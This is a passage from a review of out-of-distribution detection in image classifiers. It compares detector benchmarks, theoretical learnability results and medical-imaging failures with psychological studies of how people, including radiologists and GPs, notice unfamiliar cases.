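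If the model instead learns the narrower set, the wider values fall in the tails of its curve, so it rates them as less likely. This matches the one-sided pattern Nalisnick and colleagues found, provided that house numbers vary less than photographs of animals and vehicles. Li and colleagues, citing earlier work, add that flow models trained on raw pixels focus on correlations between pixels rather than what the picture shows.

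They also argue that even a perfect model of the familiar data would answer a different question. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input x is novel depends on the ratio

p(x | novel) / p(x)

and a model of p(x) provides only the denominator. In their example, familiar inputs follow a normal curve centred on 0 and novel ones a curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct model of the familiar data ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of about 85%. A badly wrong model centred far to the left simply ranks larger values as more novel, and its AUROC is 92%. But if the novel inputs were centred on −2 instead, the wrong model's AUROC would be 8%. The best score depends on where the novel inputs lie, and a developer who has only familiar data can't know that.

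Some researchers use typicality instead of density, testing whether an input falls where most of the familiar data lie. The two measures can disagree because, in a bell-shaped distribution with many dimensions, density is highest at the centre but hardly any points lie near it. Li and colleagues object that whether an input counts as typical depends on which property one measures. A point at the centre is very unusual in its distance from the centre but typical in the average of its coordinates.

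### Label uncertainty and feature distance are not novelty

Li and colleagues similarly criticize detectors built on classifiers because their scores don't measure the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. Scores based on the logits measure how uncertain the classifier is about which known label to assign, and scores based on features measure how far an input's features are from those of the training data.

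Many familiar inputs have uncertain labels. An ImageNet photograph may show objects from several classes, for instance, so a classifier should be uncertain which one to name. When Li and colleagues compared such photographs with novel ones, scores based on logits had an AUROC of only around 60%. Novel inputs can also receive confident labels. A small classifier trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as it labelled real trucks. Across 14 larger models and three collections of novel images, softmax score thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of novel ones on average.

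One experiment showed how feature distance fails, using a classifier trained on airplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10. The classifier reached 95% accuracy on these classes, but when it was tested on dogs, Mahalanobis distance separated them from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 53.7%. The features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, because the task had only required features that separate cats from airplanes and trucks, and dogs share many of them.

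A classifier with three classes is an extreme case, but the same thing could happen in medicine. It may have happened to the skin classifiers tested by Combalia and colleagues, which often gave the label basal cell carcinoma to pink lesions of types they had not been trained on.

To estimate how much of this error is unavoidable, Li and colleagues train an "oracle", a linear classifier, on labelled familiar and novel features. They argue that if the oracle can't separate the two groups, no detector based on those features can. The same would hold for scores based on the logits, which the network computes from the features. But calling the remaining error "irreducible", as they do, is too strong, because a detector that can draw curved boundaries, such as one based on nearest neighbours, might in principle do better than a linear one.

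Another part of the error comes from mixing useful features with many irrelevant ones. Suppose a network has 512 independent, normally distributed features, and novel inputs differ from familiar ones by three standard deviations in each of two features. Mahalanobis distance computed from only those two would have an AUROC of 99%. With all 512, random variation in the other 510 hides most of the difference, and the AUROC falls to about 65%. In tests on four ImageNet classifiers, keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But as described earlier, directions chosen for one set of novel images don't suit other sets.

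In their view, the usual improvements don't remove these errors:

- **Scale.** Larger models learn more features that separate novel from familiar images, but the developer still doesn't know which ones will matter.
- **Ensembles.** With enough familiar data, the networks can agree even on novel inputs.
- **Outlier exposure.** The network still has only the known classes to choose from. In their test, training with natural photographs as outliers did not improve the detection of handwritten digits.
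- **Combined scores.** Adding the softmax score to Mahalanobis distance helped some models detect textures but gave no clear advantage on wildlife photographs.

The argument about ensembles is the least convincing of these. Li and colleagues supported it with a Bayesian classifier, which averages over many possible settings of its weights. As they added familiar training data, the classifier got worse at detecting novel inputs, and its performance approached that of an ordinary classifier. But they applied the method only to a single linear layer, and enough familiar data can determine all of that layer's weights. In a large network, many different settings of the weights can give the same answers on familiar data and different answers elsewhere, so some disagreement that helps detect novel inputs may remain.

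### When detection can be learned at all

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether any algorithm could learn to detect novel inputs from familiar examples alone. They call detection learnable if a single algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest achievable error as the number of examples grows, for every pair of familiar and novel distributions under consideration.

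If familiar and novel inputs can come from any pair of distributions, no algorithm can always learn the best detector from familiar examples alone, because in some pairs the two kinds of input overlap. Suppose that 20% of familiar inputs and 20% of novel ones are indistinguishable, and that a share π of all inputs is novel. A detector that accepts the indistinguishable inputs has an error rate of 0.2π, and one that flags them has an error rate of 0.2(1 − π). Accepting them is better only if π is below one half, and the familiar examples contain no information about π. AUROC does not depend on π, but Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved similar impossibility results for it in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*.

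Detection can be impossible to learn even when the distributions of familiar and novel inputs don't overlap. A finite set of examples is compatible with infinitely many familiar distributions, and an input that is familiar under one may be novel under another. Fang and colleagues proved that, for detectors based on standard fully connected networks, detection with non-overlapping distributions is learnable in general only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but that helps little in practice because there are 256³⁰⁷² possible images in the CIFAR-10 format.

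For far novelty, where a minimum distance separates novel inputs from familiar ones, detection is learnable under suitable conditions, and nearest-neighbour detection approaches the best possible result. Near novelty may overlap with familiar inputs, and detection may then not be learnable. Fang and colleagues conclude that no single algorithm will work in every situation.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They let the required sample size depend on the distribution, so the algorithm can keep collecting examples until it has enough. They still find that a lack of overlap between familiar and novel inputs is not enough to make detection learnable, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. But detection becomes learnable if there is a gap between the two groups, or if the density of either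 group is smooth enough.

When the gap is known to be larger than τ, a detector can accept any input within τ of a training example and flag the rest. This rule never accepts a novel input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill in the familiar region. Garov and Chaudhuri think existing detectors may work reasonably well because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties of this kind.

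Images that look different can still have similar features. Cats and dogs look different in photographs, but the features of the classifier trained on airplanes, cats and trucks left out much of that difference. A detector that relies only on those features can't use the visual differences they omit.

### Replies to Li and colleagues

In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) largely agrees with Li and colleagues but shows that a mistake in the test can also make a detector appear to fail. One detector for scanned documents had an AUROC of 32.6%, worse than guessing, on a test that labeled memos as novel. The training data contained memos, so the detector correctly treated them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 91.1%.

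This mistake probably doesn't explain the general problem. Balachandran developed a check for it and applied it to 24 standard pairs of familiar and novel datasets. The check flagged only one pair, which Balachandran considers difficult rather than faulty. In 19 tests without the mistake, a classifier trained on labelled familiar and novel examples separated them with an AUROC of 87% to 100%, and no detector without those labels matched its performance. Li and colleagues found a similar performance gap between their oracle and ordinary detectors.

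Broad pretraining helps, even if it doesn't solve the problem in principle. In Li and colleagues' results, a detector using the softmax score accepted 66% of novel texture images as familiar with a standard network trained on ImageNet, and 48% with the largest DINOv2 model. For new categories resembling those in ImageNet, the figures were 77% and 56%. These are substantial improvements, but even with DINOv2, the detector still accepted about half of the novel images.

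One can also defend detectors as tools for flagging likely errors rather than novelty. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the softmax score for both purposes. A reviewer who mainly wants to avoid acting on wrong answers benefits when the detector flags an ambiguous familiar image, and has less need for it to flag a noisy image that the classifier has labelled correctly. This defence doesn't help much with new categories, though. A classifier that can only answer "car" or "truck" is wrong about every dog, so a good error detector would have to flag all the dogs, including those the classifier confidently labels as trucks.

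## How detectors perform as the difference becomes more subtle

### From eye scans to near novelty

Photographs of the back of the eye are easy to tell from most other images. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested two programs on 61,143 images, including chest X-rays, brain scans, skin photographs and other types of retinal scan. One was a neural network, and the other used 39 simple measurements, such as how circular the bright area is and whether the corners are dark. Both had an AUROC of 100%, and the simpler one took 31 milliseconds per image at the lowest resolution.

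However, both programs had trained on labelled examples of the images they were supposed to reject. The training data and the external test drew on the same public sources of skin photographs and endoscopy images. The result therefore applies to stray images that a developer expects. A perfect AUROC also means only that some threshold separates the two groups, and the developer still has to find it. With a fixed threshold and full-resolution images, the simpler program was 98.8% accurate on the external test, or about 180 mistakes in 15,234 images.

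Detection gets much harder when the novel images are ordinary photographs of other things. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, compared about 40 detectors under common rules. For classifiers trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the near images came mostly from 980 other categories in a larger version of the same collection. The far images were wildlife photographs, textures and a varied set of web photographs. These are some of the AUROCs for one standard classifier:

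| Detector | Near novelty | Far novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| ReAct, which clips unusually large features | 77.4% | 93.7% |
| ASH, which removes small features and rescales the rest | 78.2% | 95.7% |

ASH improved on the softmax score by more than 10 points for far novelty but by only about 2 for near novelty. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because researchers have mostly designed and tested detectors on far images. ASH achieved the best near result in their comparison, 82.2%, on a classifier trained with distorted copies of its images.

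An AUROC of 78% implies many false alarms. If the scores followed normal curves of equal width, the detector would have to flag about 71% of familiar images to catch 95% of novel ones. With an AUROC of 95.7%, it would have to flag about 22%.

Zhang and colleagues sorted the ImageNet image sets into near and far by how well detectors performed on them, which introduces the circularity described earlier. They sorted the sets for the smaller CIFAR collections by content instead, and detectors did not always perform better on the far sets. With a CIFAR-100 classifier, the softmax score had an AUROC of 80.3% for near images and 77.8% for far ones, which included handwritten digits and house numbers. Images that are obviously out of place to a person are therefore not always easier for a detector to identify.

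Large pretrained models helped somewhat. A classifier built on DINOv2 did better on both near and far images than one of the same size trained only on ImageNet. CLIP clearly improved the detection of far images, but its results on near images were inconclusive.

### Faults in the tests

Some detectors get low scores because the test counts familiar images as novel. According to earlier research that Balachandran describes, more than half the images in some widely used sets of supposedly novel images show objects from the training classes. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) point out in *ImageNet-OOD* that one test set counts "pastry dough" as a new category although ImageNet has a "dough" class, and that another counts "basin" as new although many of the basin photographs look just like those in ImageNet's "lakeside" class.

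To build a cleaner test, the researchers removed categories that contain an ImageNet class or fall within one. They then spent 20 hours choosing classes that people could tell apart from the ImageNet ones and six more checking the images, which left 31,807 images in 637 classes. In tests of nine detectors across 13 network designs, the newer detectors were hardly better than the softmax score at finding new categories in this set. The set can't be used to test whether a detector flags an unfamiliar species, because the researchers left out all living things, which the underlying catalogue classifies inconsistently.

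A different fault explains the AUROC of 32.6% that Balachandran found for memos in a test on scanned documents. The detector had learned what was familiar from a training set that contained memos, but the test counted memos as novel. The detector rated memos as more familiar than new documents of the other types, which largely reversed the correct order under the test's labels. Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour distance also appeared to perform poorly, at 55.5% and 63.4%.

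Balachandran retrained the model without memos, which raised the detector's AUROC to 91.1%. A simpler correction was to keep the original model and use advertisements, which it had never trained on, as the novel class. This gave an AUROC of 93.6%. Leaving resumes, forms and scientific documents out of training, one at a time, gave AUROCs between 82% and 89%.

The leak had taught the network to separate memos from the other documents, so a classifier trained with labels did this perfectly, while no ordinary detector reached 65%. A truly new class that is hard to detect is usually hard for the labelled classifier too. Balachandran's check for leaks therefore looks for classes that the labelled classifier separates well but ordinary detectors do not. It caught 18 of 20 deliberately leaked classes and raised one false alarm in 32 clean tests.

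### The detector and the classifier as a pair

The training method made a large difference to the results for the 56 classifiers that Krumpl and colleagues tested. These are averages over all 21 detectors and eight sets of novel images, for five of the classifiers:

| Training method | Accuracy on familiar images | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong training against deliberate attacks | 54.6% | 70.6% | 73.2% |
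| Standard | 76.2% | 89.1% | 42.1% |
| AugMix (distorted copies of images) | 77.6% | 89.7% | 40.8% |
| CutMix (patches swapped between images) | 78.6% | 79.7% | 58.9% |
| TorchVision 2 (several techniques together) | 80.9% | 74.3% | 62.9% |

Replacing the standard classifier with the most accurate one would raise accuracy by almost 5 points and lower AUROC by about 15. Krumpl and colleagues found that methods such as CutMix compress the features into a smaller range and make the top logits more similar, so familiar and novel images overlap more.

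Higher accuracy isn't itself the cause. Among classifiers at least as accurate as the standard one, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was only −0.08, and another classifier with 79.9% accuracy had an AUROC of 86.7%. The detector needs to be tested again whenever the classifier changes, even if the new classifier is more accurate.

Krumpl and colleagues found that the kind of novelty explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, more than any other factor. The pairing of detector and training method explained 21%, rising to about a third when they left out near novelty, on which most detectors struggle whatever the classifier. Results also varied a lot on images as simple as handwritten digits, so a detector that reliably finds unfamiliar photographs may still miss digits after a change of training method.

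Detectors with the same name can perform differently. GRAM came second in this comparison but was among the worst on ImageNet in the one by Zhang and colleagues, with an AUROC of 61.7% for near images. Krumpl and colleagues used a version that follows the original design and draws on the network's intermediate layers, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

### Noise, drawings and two objects at once

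In most of these tests, every novel image belongs to a new category. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the familiar group included noisy, blurred and redrawn pictures of the known classes. The AUROC for near novelty fell by more than 10 points for most detectors, and from 76.0% to 60.8% for the softmax score. The detectors flagged many of the altered pictures as novel, along with the new categories. Zhang and colleagues consider this a fault, because a person sorting dogs from cars wouldn't call a blurry dog unknown.

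Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found that newer detectors are especially prone to reacting to changes in a picture's appearance rather than to new classes. They matched pictures by their distance from the nearest ImageNet photograph, measured with features from a separate network. At equal distance, the newer detectors picked out artworks and other renditions of known classes more easily than photographs of new classes. Zooming in on one photograph of an ostrich left the classifier's answer unchanged but moved the picture almost 40% of the way down the familiarity rankings of two detectors. Detectors also reacted strongly to changed conditions when they ran on networks with random weights, which had not learned any categories.

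Detectors may still miss changed conditions. In *Expecting The Unexpected*, Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023) tested detectors on five kinds of unusual image, four of which show only known classes. The table gives AUROCs for three detectors on one classifier. ViM combines features with logits, and this version of Mahalanobis distance averages over all layers of the network.

| Kind of image | Softmax | ViM | Mahalanobis |
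|---|---|---|---|
| New categories | 90.6% | 95.8% | 89.2% |
| Pixels altered to mislead the classifier | 58.5% | 56.9% | 85.6% |
| Computer-generated images | 64.8% | 61.0% | 72.5% |
| Severe blur, noise, snow or brightness | 78.6% | 79.8% | 95.6% |
| Two known classes in one picture | 71.9% | 68.5% | 26.1% |

ViM was the best of the three at finding new categories and the worst at finding altered pixels. Mahalanobis distance was excellent at detecting blur and noise, but it scored pictures with two known classes as more familiar than ordinary pictures.

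Those pictures are the test's closest example of contextual oddity. A security system shown a knife next to a hat might label the picture "hat" and let it through. To check that the second object made the difference, Guille-Escuret and colleagues also tested similar photographs with only one of the known classes, and detection dropped to about the level of guessing.

They also combined several scores by modelling how the scores vary together on familiar images. On this classifier, the combination raised the average AUROC over the five kinds from 77.6% for the best single detector to 84.4%. On a second classifier, the gain was only about 2 points.

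### What should a detector flag?

Zhang and colleagues count it as a mistake when a detector flags a blurry picture of a dog as out-of-distribution, but the classifier may have misidentified that dog. It was right on only 54% of the wider set of familiar pictures in their test.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, therefore propose to judge detectors by whether the classifier's answer is correct. A detector should reject every image that the classifier gets wrong and accept every image that it gets right, whatever the source. Their measure is

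detection error rate = (right answers rejected + wrong answers accepted) / all images

Zhu and colleagues want a detector to accept an image if the classifier labels it correctly and reject it otherwise. This agrees with the usual standard for images from new categories, which the classifier cannot label correctly. The two standards differ on familiar images that the classifier gets wrong, which the usual tests expect a detector to accept. They also differ on images taken under changed conditions, which Zhu and colleagues want accepted when the classifier is right.

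Counting only correctly classified images as familiar can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Zhu and colleagues compared the softmax score with GradNorm, a detector based on the network's gradients. They set each detector to accept 95% of familiar images and measured the share of novel images it also accepted. The softmax score was 27.5 percentage points worse than GradNorm when all familiar test images were included, but 16.6 points better when only correctly classified ones counted as familiar. Misclassified images often have a low top probability, so a softmax threshold lenient enough to accept them also lets in many novel images.

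Krumpl and colleagues found the same split. The softmax score separated novel images from correctly classified familiar ones with an AUROC of 90.7%, but from misclassified familiar ones with only 67.7%. GRAM scored 89.7% in both comparisons, but it was no better than guessing at telling the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones. A hospital would do better with the softmax score for catching errors of all kinds, and with GRAM for checking whether its patients differ from those in the training data.

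Zhu and colleagues tested detectors on 45 classifiers and eight sets of test images, and concluded that no detector consistently beat the softmax score by a significant margin. They infer that the field may have overestimated its progress. However, the comparison depends on the threshold. When the threshold accepted 99% of correctly classified training images, the softmax score had an error rate of 31.8% on the VGG19 classifier, and ReAct had 33.7%. When it accepted 95%, ReAct was slightly better, at 21.2% against 21.8%. The averages also depend on the choice of test images, since four of the eight sets contained only new categories.

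There is a good case for keeping the older standard too. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky point out that systems that keep learning must recognise new categories in order to collect examples of them. A reviewer also has different work to do when the classifier gives two known diseases similar scores than when the disease is missing from its list. Blur remains a risk even when the classifier gets a badly blurred photograph right, because it may get the next one from the same camera wrong.

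Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, propose a compromise that measures how far a change in the inputs affects what the model computes. If p is the density of the training data, q the density of the new inputs and f the model's output, their measure is

S = −E_q[∇f(X) · ∇log(q(X)/p(X))]

The first gradient points in the direction in which the output rises fastest. The second points towards inputs that have become more common. S is large when the two are aligned and zero when they are at right angles. In an experiment with two features, the model was most sensitive to changes that raised one feature and lowered the other. Both the model's error and the size of S peaked when the inputs shifted in that direction, while a score based only on density barely changed with the direction of the shift.

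Such a detector should ignore ink that doesn't affect the diagnosis. It is less suited to detecting new categories, where the model's insensitivity may be the problem. For example, with the classifier trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, the detector could miss dogs for the same reason that Mahalanobis distance did.

### Red ink, black ink and the Invisible Gorilla Effect

Anthony and colleagues found that detectors were usually better at detecting a small mark when it resembled the part of the image that the classifier relied on. For example, an ink mark was usually easier to detect when it looked more like the skin lesion next to it, which is the opposite of what one would expect. They named this the Invisible Gorilla Effect, after the experiment in which people counting basketball passes failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit.

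Researchers labelled the artefacts in 11,355 images by colour and tested 40 detectors, with 3,795 settings, on seven benchmarks. The images included skin photographs, chest X-rays, and factory inspection pictures of pills and metal nuts. For the tests on skin photographs, classifiers learned to tell malignant from benign lesions using 25,266 photographs without ink, rulers or colour charts. The average lesion was reddish brown, so red ink counted as similar to the lesions, and black, purple and green ink as dissimilar.

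With Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black. The classifier also did worse on photographs with the marks that detectors tended to miss. Its accuracy was about 9 points lower with black ink than on clean photographs, and about 20 points lower with purple ink.

Photographs with red marks might differ from the others in some other way, such as coming from a different clinic. To rule this out, Anthony and colleagues recoloured the colour charts in some skin photographs. They turned red, orange and yellow charts black and gave the remaining charts the average colour of a lesion, keeping the texture. Most detectors then did better on the charts given the lesion colour. If something else in the photographs had caused the original difference, the charts that were originally red, orange or yellow should still have been easier to detect.

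In a second experiment, Anthony and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise an enlarged heart, which appears as a bright area on a chest X-ray. The test images contained small added squares. Bright squares were easier to detect, and the AUROC fell by an average of 6.3% from the brightest to the darkest. When the researchers darkened the hearts in all the training images and trained new classifiers, dark squares were easier to detect, with a difference of 4.3% in the other direction.

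On the real skin photographs, detectors that use the network's internal features lost an average of 7.1 points for dissimilar colours, while those that rely mainly on its last layers lost 1.5. Only one detector, which rebuilds the image with a diffusion model and measures the pixel error, had no loss in any of the three skin comparisons.

The 7.1-point loss averages two very different results. For the detectors that use internal features, the loss was about 12 points for ink but only about 2 for colour charts, and about 4 for the recoloured charts. The 12-point figure is based on few photographs, because Anthony and colleagues had only 22 with red ink alone, compared with 839 with black and 1,481 with purple. They repeated the training 25 times and found a statistically significant difference between red and green ink, but every repetition used the same 22 red-ink photographs. There is therefore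 stronger evidence that colour matters than that its effect is 12 points or more.

They also picked the best settings separately for each type of artefact, which no clinic could do in advance. With Mahalanobis distance, the choice of layer alone could make the effect disappear.

Anthony and colleagues' explanation is that colour differences lie along high-variance feature directions, to which Mahalanobis distance gives less weight. To test this, they split the features into independent directions and measured how well each one separated similar from dissimilar artefacts. Directions with more variance tended to separate the colours better, with a rank correlation of 0.47. This supports the explanation but does not rule out other causes.

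The first of two remedies tested was to vary the colours of the training images at random. Strong variation reduced the gap between red and dissimilar ink from about 16 to 10 points for nearest-neighbour distance, but increased it from 6 to 10 for another detector. It also lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 points.

The second remedy removes the five directions most sensitive to artefact colour before computing the score. If the columns of U are those directions and F is the list of features, the detector uses

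F⊥ = (I − UUᵀ)F

Removing these directions clearly narrowed the gap for several detectors that use internal features. Anthony and colleagues found the directions with colour charts and tested the correction on ink, so it carried over from one artefact to another. But a developer still needs sample artefacts in different colours to find the directions, and removing those directions could make a detector miss a novel input that differs from familiar ones mainly in colour.

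## How people recognise that something is unfamiliar

Psychologists infer how people notice that something is unfamiliar from their answers and response times, because people don't produce a novelty score that researchers can record directly. A person may recognise something as unfamiliar because it matches nothing they remember, because it contradicts what they expected, or because it fits none of the explanations they try.

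### Memory for pictures

In *Learning 10,000 Pictures*, Standing (1973) showed five students 10,000 photographs over five days, for five seconds each. The students then looked at 160 pairs, each with one photograph from the series and one new one, and chose the one that seemed more familiar. On average, they chose wrongly on about 27 pairs, so they were right 83% of the time. Standing assumed that they had guessed correctly on about 27 other pairs, which leaves 66% of pairs in which they remembered the photograph. At that rate, they would have remembered about 6,600 of the 10,000 photographs.

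The percentage of correct choices in such a test is also an estimate of the observer's AUROC.

Brady, Konkle and colleagues (2008), in *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details*, varied how closely new pictures resembled ones people had already seen. Fourteen observers saw 2,500 objects for three seconds each. They were then shown pairs of one old and one new object and picked the one they had seen. They were right in 92.5% of pairs when the new object was of a kind they had not seen, 87.6% when it was a different object of the same kind as the old one, and 87.2% when it was the same object in a different state or position.

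Close resemblance lowered people's scores by only about 5 percentage points. Six of the detectors that Zhang and colleagues tested on ImageNet scored 9 to 19 points lower on near novelty than on far novelty, but the people had an easier task because they saw the old object next to the new one and only had to decide which they remembered.

Brady and colleagues also asked the observers to report any picture they had already seen. About one in eight pictures came up a second time. The observers correctly treated 98.7% of new pictures as new and caught 96% of the repeats, which gives a d′ of about 4. They still caught about 80% of repeats when more than 1,000 other pictures had come in between.

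These tests measure memory for particular pictures, whereas a reviewer has to sense whether the kind of thing pictured is familiar. For example, a dermatologist has never seen the next patient's mole before, but it is not a novel input for a skin classifier, because moles are a familiar kind of lesion.

People also remember pictures less well when the pictures are all of one kind. *False memories when viewing overlapping scenes* describes an experiment in which people recognised about 85% of 400 pictures of doors. Accuracy fell by 20% when the researchers removed the details surrounding the doors, so people had apparently remembered some doors by what was next to them. In a clinic, a familiar background might make an unfamiliar lesion seem familiar. Individuals can also differ a lot. One person Standing tested separately chose wrongly on 30 of 80 pairs after seeing 1,000 photographs, whereas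 the main group averaged about 9 wrong choices.

People can also recognise quickly that they know nothing about a subject. In *Knowing That You Don't Know*, Klin, Guzmán and Levine (1997) extended work by Glucksberg and McCloskey (1981) to stories, asking people to answer questions as fast as possible. People sometimes answered "don't know" faster when the story had not mentioned the matter than when it had stated that the answer was unknown. One explanation is that they can stop as soon as nothing relevant comes to mind, whereas a remembered statement takes time to check.

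People sometimes conclude that something is new to them because they don't remember it. Someone who can't remember shaking hands with a president can be fairly sure it never happened, because it would be hard to forget. An experienced dermatologist could use the same reasoning to conclude that a striking lesion is new to them. This reasoning is less reliable for an unremarkable lesion, which the dermatologist might have seen and forgotten.

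### Trick playing cards

A red six of spades is a contextual oddity because its colour and suit are both familiar but don't belong together. In *On the Perception of Incongruity*, Bruner and Postman (1949) showed 28 students five playing cards each, one to four of which had the wrong colour for their suit. Each card appeared for 10 milliseconds at first, then for longer and longer, up to one second, until the student had named it correctly twice in a row.

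The students recognised normal cards after 28 milliseconds on average and trick cards after 114 milliseconds. They had recognised every normal card by 350 milliseconds, but failed to recognise about 10% of the trick cards even after one second.

27 of the 28 students reported a trick card as a normal one before getting it right. Faced with a red six of spades, they might confidently report a six of spades or a six of hearts, depending on whether they went by the shape or the colour. Half of the students also reported compromise colours for the red trick cards, such as purple for the red six of spades. In six cases, a student gave the same type of wrong answer more than 50 times and never recognised the card.

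Some students sensed that something was wrong before they could say what. Six of them complained about the position of the symbols. One, shown black hearts, said that the spades were the wrong way up. Four of the six eventually recognised the card. Because Bruner and Postman timed correct naming, their figures probably overstate how long people need to notice that something is odd. A reviewer can hold back a case without naming what is wrong with it.

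Students recognised trick cards much faster after they had already seen one. They needed 360 milliseconds to recognise a trick card if it was the first card they saw, and 420 milliseconds if they had seen only normal cards before it. After one earlier trick card they needed 230 milliseconds, and after two or three they needed 84. Practice with the equipment can't explain much of this, since practice with normal cards didn't help.

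These figures can't all be ordinary averages. By these numbers, a student who saw four trick cards would have needed about 190 milliseconds on average, and one who saw fewer would have needed longer, so the overall average could not have been 114 milliseconds. The direction of the effects is more reliable than their size.

Bruner and Postman's explanation, that people resist perceiving the unexpected, is also in some doubt. FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one replication, by Horner and Tung (2011), with a mixed outcome. Horner and Tung found their results inconsistent with resistance. People may instead fill in what they can't see clearly. Someone who has glimpsed the shape of a spade for 30 milliseconds and is unsure of the colour has good reason to guess black.

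Either explanation is a problem for a reviewer who has just approved hundreds of normal cases. Either also suggests that showing reviewers a few odd cases in advance would help. But the students saw only one type of oddity, a reversed colour, so we can't tell from the experiment whether practice with one type would help with another.

### When no explanation fits

Often no single detail is wrong, and the observer notices only that the details don't fit together. The psychologist Gary Klein studied this in firefighters and other experienced workers. In Klein's account of sensemaking, people interpret a situation through a frame, such as a story about what is happening, and use it to decide what to look for and what should happen next. When an observation doesn't fit the frame, they can explain it away, look for more information or replace the frame.

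In a case from Klein's interviews, a fire lieutenant led a crew into a house to put out what seemed to be a kitchen fire. Water had less effect than it should have, and the living room was too hot and too quiet for a fire of that kind. The lieutenant ordered everyone out without knowing what was wrong. The main fire was in the basement, and the floor collapsed soon afterwards.

The lieutenant only needed to know how a kitchen fire behaves and notice that this one behaved differently, without recognising it as a basement fire. A doctor could similarly distrust a classifier's diagnosis that fits the photograph but not the patient's age or how fast the lesion grew. If the classifier received only the photograph, no detector that works from the classifier's features could pick up the mismatch.

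People can explain an oddity away. A student in Bruner and Postman's experiment described a red six of clubs as a six of clubs in red light, which accounted for the colour and left nothing unusual to report.

The lieutenant's story shows how such a judgement can work, but it is poor evidence of how often such judgements are right. Klein heard the story after the floor had collapsed. If the crew had left an ordinary kitchen fire unnecessarily, the lieutenant would have had little reason to tell it.

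### A first glance at a scan

Radiologists can form an impression of an image before they have time to move their eyes. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) reviews experiments on this. In one, Kundel and Nodine showed radiologists X-rays for 200 milliseconds. The radiologists classified about 70% of them correctly, compared with almost all of them when they had unlimited time.

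Evans and colleagues showed radiologists mammograms (breast X-rays) for between 250 milliseconds and two seconds each and asked them to judge whether each one was normal. The radiologists did better than chance at every duration. But when they had to mark the most suspicious place on an outline of the breast, they did no better than chance, even when they were confident that the image was abnormal.

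In one experiment, radiologists did better than chance at recognising abnormal cases when they saw only the opposite breast, which had no visible cancer, so their judgement can't have depended on happening to look straight at a tumour. Brennan and colleagues found the same with mammograms taken three years before the cancer became visible. Wu and Wolfe conclude that something about the texture of the tissue is abnormal and that experts have become sensitive to it.

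Observers who perform better than chance can still make many errors. If Kundel and Nodine's radiologists made both kinds of error equally often, they caught 70% of abnormal images and wrongly flagged 30% of normal ones, a d′ of about 1. In breast screening, three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer (Wolfe, 2016, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*). An observer with those error rates would flag two or three of them, along with about 300 healthy women.

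Radiologists are also trained to find cancer, so these experiments don't test how they respond to a disease they have never encountered. The experiments do show that an expert can sense that an image is abnormal without being able to say where or why. If the reviewing software requires a location or a reason, that impression may not be recorded.

### Hunches about patients

Doctors call a similar impression of a patient a "gut feeling". Studies of its accuracy usually report sensitivity, which in medicine means the detection rate rather than d′, and specificity, which is 100% minus the false alarm rate.

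Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012), in *Clinicians’ gut feeling about serious infections in children*, asked doctors in Flanders to record at the end of each consultation whether the history and examination suggested a serious illness, and whether they had a feeling that something was wrong, even if they were unsure why. Of 3,369 children who did not seem seriously ill on examination, six later went into hospital with a serious infection. The doctors had recorded a gut feeling for two of these six and for 44 of the others.

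Oliva-Fanlo, March and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value*, gave 155 general practitioners (GPs) in Spain a questionnaire to complete after each consultation. The GPs reported a sense of alarm about 22% of their patients. Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the role of GPs’ gut feelings in diagnosing cancer*, combined four studies and found that the odds of a cancer diagnosis were about four times higher when the GP had recorded a gut feeling. The counts in these publications make it possible to compare the results:

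| Patients | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that were right | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flanders, children who did not seem seriously ill | 33% | 1.3% | 4% | 1.8 |
| Spain, adults with a new complaint | 59% | 21% | 12% | 1.1 |
| Denmark, general practice | 27% | 6% | 3% | 1.0 |
| Norway, general practice | 71% | 28% | 4% | 1.1 |
| Six European countries, abdominal symptoms | 50% | 17% | 6% | 1.0 |
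| Denmark, patients already on a cancer pathway | 33% | 21% | 24% | 0.4 |

The four studies of adults in general practice have detection rates from 27% to 71%, but d′ is close to 1 in all of them, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 76%. The Norwegian GPs caught more cancers than the Danish ones mainly because they flagged patients more readily. The higher d′ for Flanders depends on two children, and would have been about 1.3 if the doctors had missed one of them. The low value in the last row is less surprising, because all of these patients had already given their doctors some reason for concern.

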